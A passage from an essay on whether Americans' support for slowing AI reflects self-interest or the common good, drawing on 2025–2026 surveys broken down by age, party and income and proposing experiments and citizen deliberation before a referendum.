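Self-interest has a clearer effect when people can easily see what they stand to lose. Donald Green and Ann Gerken found in 1989 that smokers were much more opposed to smoking restrictions and cigarette taxes than non-smokers. A smoker knows what a cigarette tax will cost him, and he pays it every week. In 2001, Dennis Chong and two colleagues reported experiments in which people were more likely to follow their own interest if their stake was clear, or if the interviewer had prompted them to think about it.

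If the same is true of AI, the people most likely to vote for themselves are those who can already see how its pace affects them. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), he imagines self-driving trucks running on the motorway all day and night. A patient whom a future drug would save doesn't know that a pause might prevent her from getting it, so she is more likely to vote on what she thinks is good for the country. This pattern causes Wolff's problem, in which only the people who gain from slowing AI vote for themselves.

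Telling people about a threat to jobs may not be enough to change their politics. In three survey experiments, the political scientist Baobao Zhang (2019) gave American workers information about automation. It convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their opinions on welfare, immigration or trade. She did not ask about slowing automation itself, which is more obviously connected to the threat. The information was also about American workers in general, and a forecast about their own jobs might have had more effect.

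### What people say about the pace of AI

Surveys have repeatedly found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. The first three rows of the next table come, in order, from AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and the Pew Research Center survey in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* gives the age figure in the fourth row. The last row is a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the overall result, and *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives the figures by age.

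| Date and sample | Answer | All | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, 2,123 adults | Businesses should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time" | 77% | 74% (Gen Z) | 91% (Baby Boomers) |
| December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, not rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | Higher | Lower |
| February 2026, 5,119 adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | 61–65% | 61–65% |
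| May 2026, US adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | A smaller majority | 79% (65 and over) |
| September 2026, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) |

The wording of these questions varies a lot. Hardly anyone opposes getting something right the first time, so the 77% in the first row is weak evidence of support for a slowdown. The 80% in the second row is stronger evidence, because the question mentioned that caution might have a downside.

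Someone can also think that AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular measure to slow it. Pointer reports AP-NORC's age figures as the share of people who think AI "should be slowed", which blurs this distinction. All five questions leave out how long a slowdown would last and what respondents would have to give up.

The questions in a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken on 16–18 September 2026, were closer to policy. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted to slow it down. But most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The country could do both if China slowed down too, or if the US lead was large enough to survive a delay. A referendum on an American pause might force many of these people to choose between slowing AI and staying ahead of China.

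### Age, party and work

The surveys show no consistent difference between the young and the old. Older people were the most cautious in two of them and younger people in two others, and Pew's survey, the largest, found almost no difference.

Older Americans' views are hard to reconcile with the idea that people vote according to how many years they have left. On Bostrom's figures, 80-year-old Judith should want superintelligence immediately, yet majorities of older Americans think AI is already moving too fast. They aren't especially pessimistic about medicine. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 63% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to be good for medical research, compared with 43% of people under 30. Perhaps few of them connect that research with their own survival, or believe that AI could extend life by centuries. They may also care more about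 their grandchildren than about their own remaining years.

Differences between parties are often larger. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. At the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. The two organisations use different samples and questions, so the gap between the parties may not have grown. But President Trump had publicly rejected a slowdown shortly before the September poll, and some Republicans may have adopted his view.

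Personal stakes probably don't explain the difference between the parties. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 33% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans, including people who lean towards each party, expected AI to have a negative effect on them personally. This 4-point gap is much smaller than the 22-point gap in AP-NORC's poll, which fits the older finding that party matters more than personal circumstances.

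The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. It asked how worried they were about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, and whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

| Age | Worried about their own job or hours | Government has done too little |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 70% |
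| 30–49 | 44% | 57% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 8% | 73% |

The age group most worried about its own work was the least likely to want more regulation. People aged 65 and over were the most likely to say that the government had done too little, although nearly three quarters of them were not working. If people wanted regulation mainly because they feared for their own jobs, the most worried age group should have been the most likely to want it.

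However, comparing age groups can hide what individuals think. Among people aged 30 to 49, the worried ones might still be the ones who want more regulation. The pattern also weakened later in the year. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated the question about regulation in June and July, the figure had risen to 64% among people aged 30 to 49 and fallen to 70% in the oldest group.

The same surveys found that opposition to new data centres "in your area" rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while people's expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. The rise could reflect self-interest, with people reacting to noticeable local problems such as noise or higher electricity bills, or it could be a response to political campaigns about data centres. Asking half the sample about their own area and the other half about another state would help to distinguish these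 explanations.

### Income and country

Richer Americans are more likely to expect AI to benefit them. In Pew's survey, 34% of people with upper incomes expected it to affect them positively and 24% negatively. Among people with lower incomes, 17% expected a positive effect, 32% expected a negative one, and 27% weren't sure. Bostrom and Jones both give reasons for poorer people to want faster progress, but those reasons assume that the poor will share in the gains. Many poorer Americans don't seem to expect this. Poorer Americans also worry more about job displacement, which Tech Newsday reports is a concern for 56% of people in households earning under $50,000 a year and 47% of people in richer households.

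Even so, more upper-income people expected AI's effect on society to be negative (33%) than positive (23%). Many of them evidently distinguish between what is good for them and what is good for everyone. Similarly, CBS News found that more workers thought AI would make their own job easier than harder, though workers tended to think it would reduce the number of jobs overall.

Americans may be unusually worried. In a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with only 16% in South Korea. A lack of exposure to AI does not easily explain South Koreans' low concern, since the Bank of Korea later found that young people's employment had fallen sharply in the industries most exposed to AI.

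*What is Work For?* (2026), a study of workers in several countries, measures fear for one's own job separately from fear for society. In Denmark and especially India, workers who actively use AI are more likely to think it threatens their own job (by 0.28 standard deviations) but less likely to think it threatens society (by 0.17). People who work mainly for status worry a lot about their own jobs and less about society, while those who work mainly for money worry most about society. A general question about whether AI is a threat would therefore mix two fears, one of which can be high while the other is low.

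### What agreement between groups could mean

Old and young people gave similar answers, as did Asian and white Americans. They may agree because slowing AI is in everyone's interest, because they hold the same beliefs about what is good for the country, or because they don't know how a slowdown would affect them.

Pew's figures make it unlikely that expected personal harm is the whole explanation. In its survey, 63% of adults said that AI was advancing too quickly, but only 31% expected it to affect them negatively. So at least 32% thought it was advancing too quickly without expecting it to be bad for them. Even if everyone who was unsure about the personal effect said "too quickly", at least 13% of adults expected AI to do them some good and still thought it was moving too fast. Asian adults were about twice as likely to expect a positive personal effect as a negative one (41% against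 20%), yet about six in ten or more said AI was advancing too quickly.

These people aren't necessarily putting the common good first. Emil, the translator who used a year's delay to retrain, might expect AI to improve his life over the next twenty years and still want it to arrive later. A self-interested voter would compare how they would fare with and without a slowdown, but Pew asked only about the effect of AI.

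The figures also show how Wolff's problem could arise. If the 31% who expect a negative effect all voted to slow AI for their own sake, only about 28% of everyone else would need to join them for a majority. The proposal could pass even if most people thought it was bad for the country.

An experiment could help separate the possible explanations. Researchers would give some people a forecast of how a twelve-month pause would affect their own income, and others new evidence that AI is much less dangerous than they had thought. They would then ask people about the pause. The table shows the expected result if most people initially support it.

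| Why people agree | After learning the effect on their own income | After learning that AI is less dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| They vote for themselves, and know that added safety outweighs any loss at work | They still agree | They divide according to who gains at work |
| They vote for the common good, and believe that AI is dangerous | They still agree | They turn against the pause together |
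| They vote for themselves, but don't know how the pause would affect their work | They divide | They turn against the pause together |

Only people in the first row clearly share an interest and know it. People in the second row are answering the question the jury theorem requires if they also share a standard for the common good. People in the third row would stop agreeing as they learned more, so a large majority today would be poor evidence of what they would want with full information.

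Real people would give messier results, but researchers already have most of the tools to study them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers in Stockholm and Gothenburg, uses a conjoint experiment on AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Their choices show which features matter to them. Researchers could estimate how people weigh their own money against public safety by making one feature a gain or loss of $2,000 for the respondent and another a fall in the risk of catastrophe.

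*What is Work For?* measures what workers have at stake in their jobs by asking what guaranteed income, from 60% to 120% of their salary, would persuade them to quit. Someone who would leave for 60% has less at stake than someone who wants 120%. Researchers could check whether people with more at stake are more likely to support a pause that protects their work.

Following the same people over time would also help. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. If enough of them later lose work to AI, researchers can see whether they become more supportive of slowing it than similar people who kept their jobs. Such a change would be much better evidence of self-interest than a difference between age groups.

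### Discussing the question before voting

*Voting and Democracy* (1995) distinguishes what people aim at when they vote from what they ought to aim at. Surveys can only help establish what people do aim at, but a country might be able to influence those aims by how it organises the decision.

In *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Landemore (2009) imagines friends lost in a forest who vote on whether to walk north or north-west. They all want to get out, so the majority's choice is a prediction about which way is better. If one of them had left her tent to the north, her vote might be partly about the tent. Landemore thinks political votes often mix prediction with settling competing interests in this way, which may make majority rule less precise than it needs to be.

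She recommends that people deliberate first and vote afterwards, because discussion is better for working out a problem and voting for choosing between the answers. Before a referendum on AI, randomly chosen citizens could discuss what a pause would do and who would lose from it. They could then say separately whether a pause would be good for them and whether it would be good for the country. If 80 of 100 people said a pause would be bad for the country and 52 still voted for it, everyone could see that Wolff's problem had occurred.

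Discussion won't necessarily make people vote less selfishly. A bookkeeper who arrives at the discussion with a general opinion about AI might learn from the experts that her job is next to be automated. She would then understand the policy and her stake in it better, and the experiments by Chong and his colleagues suggest that she would be more likely to vote in her own interest.
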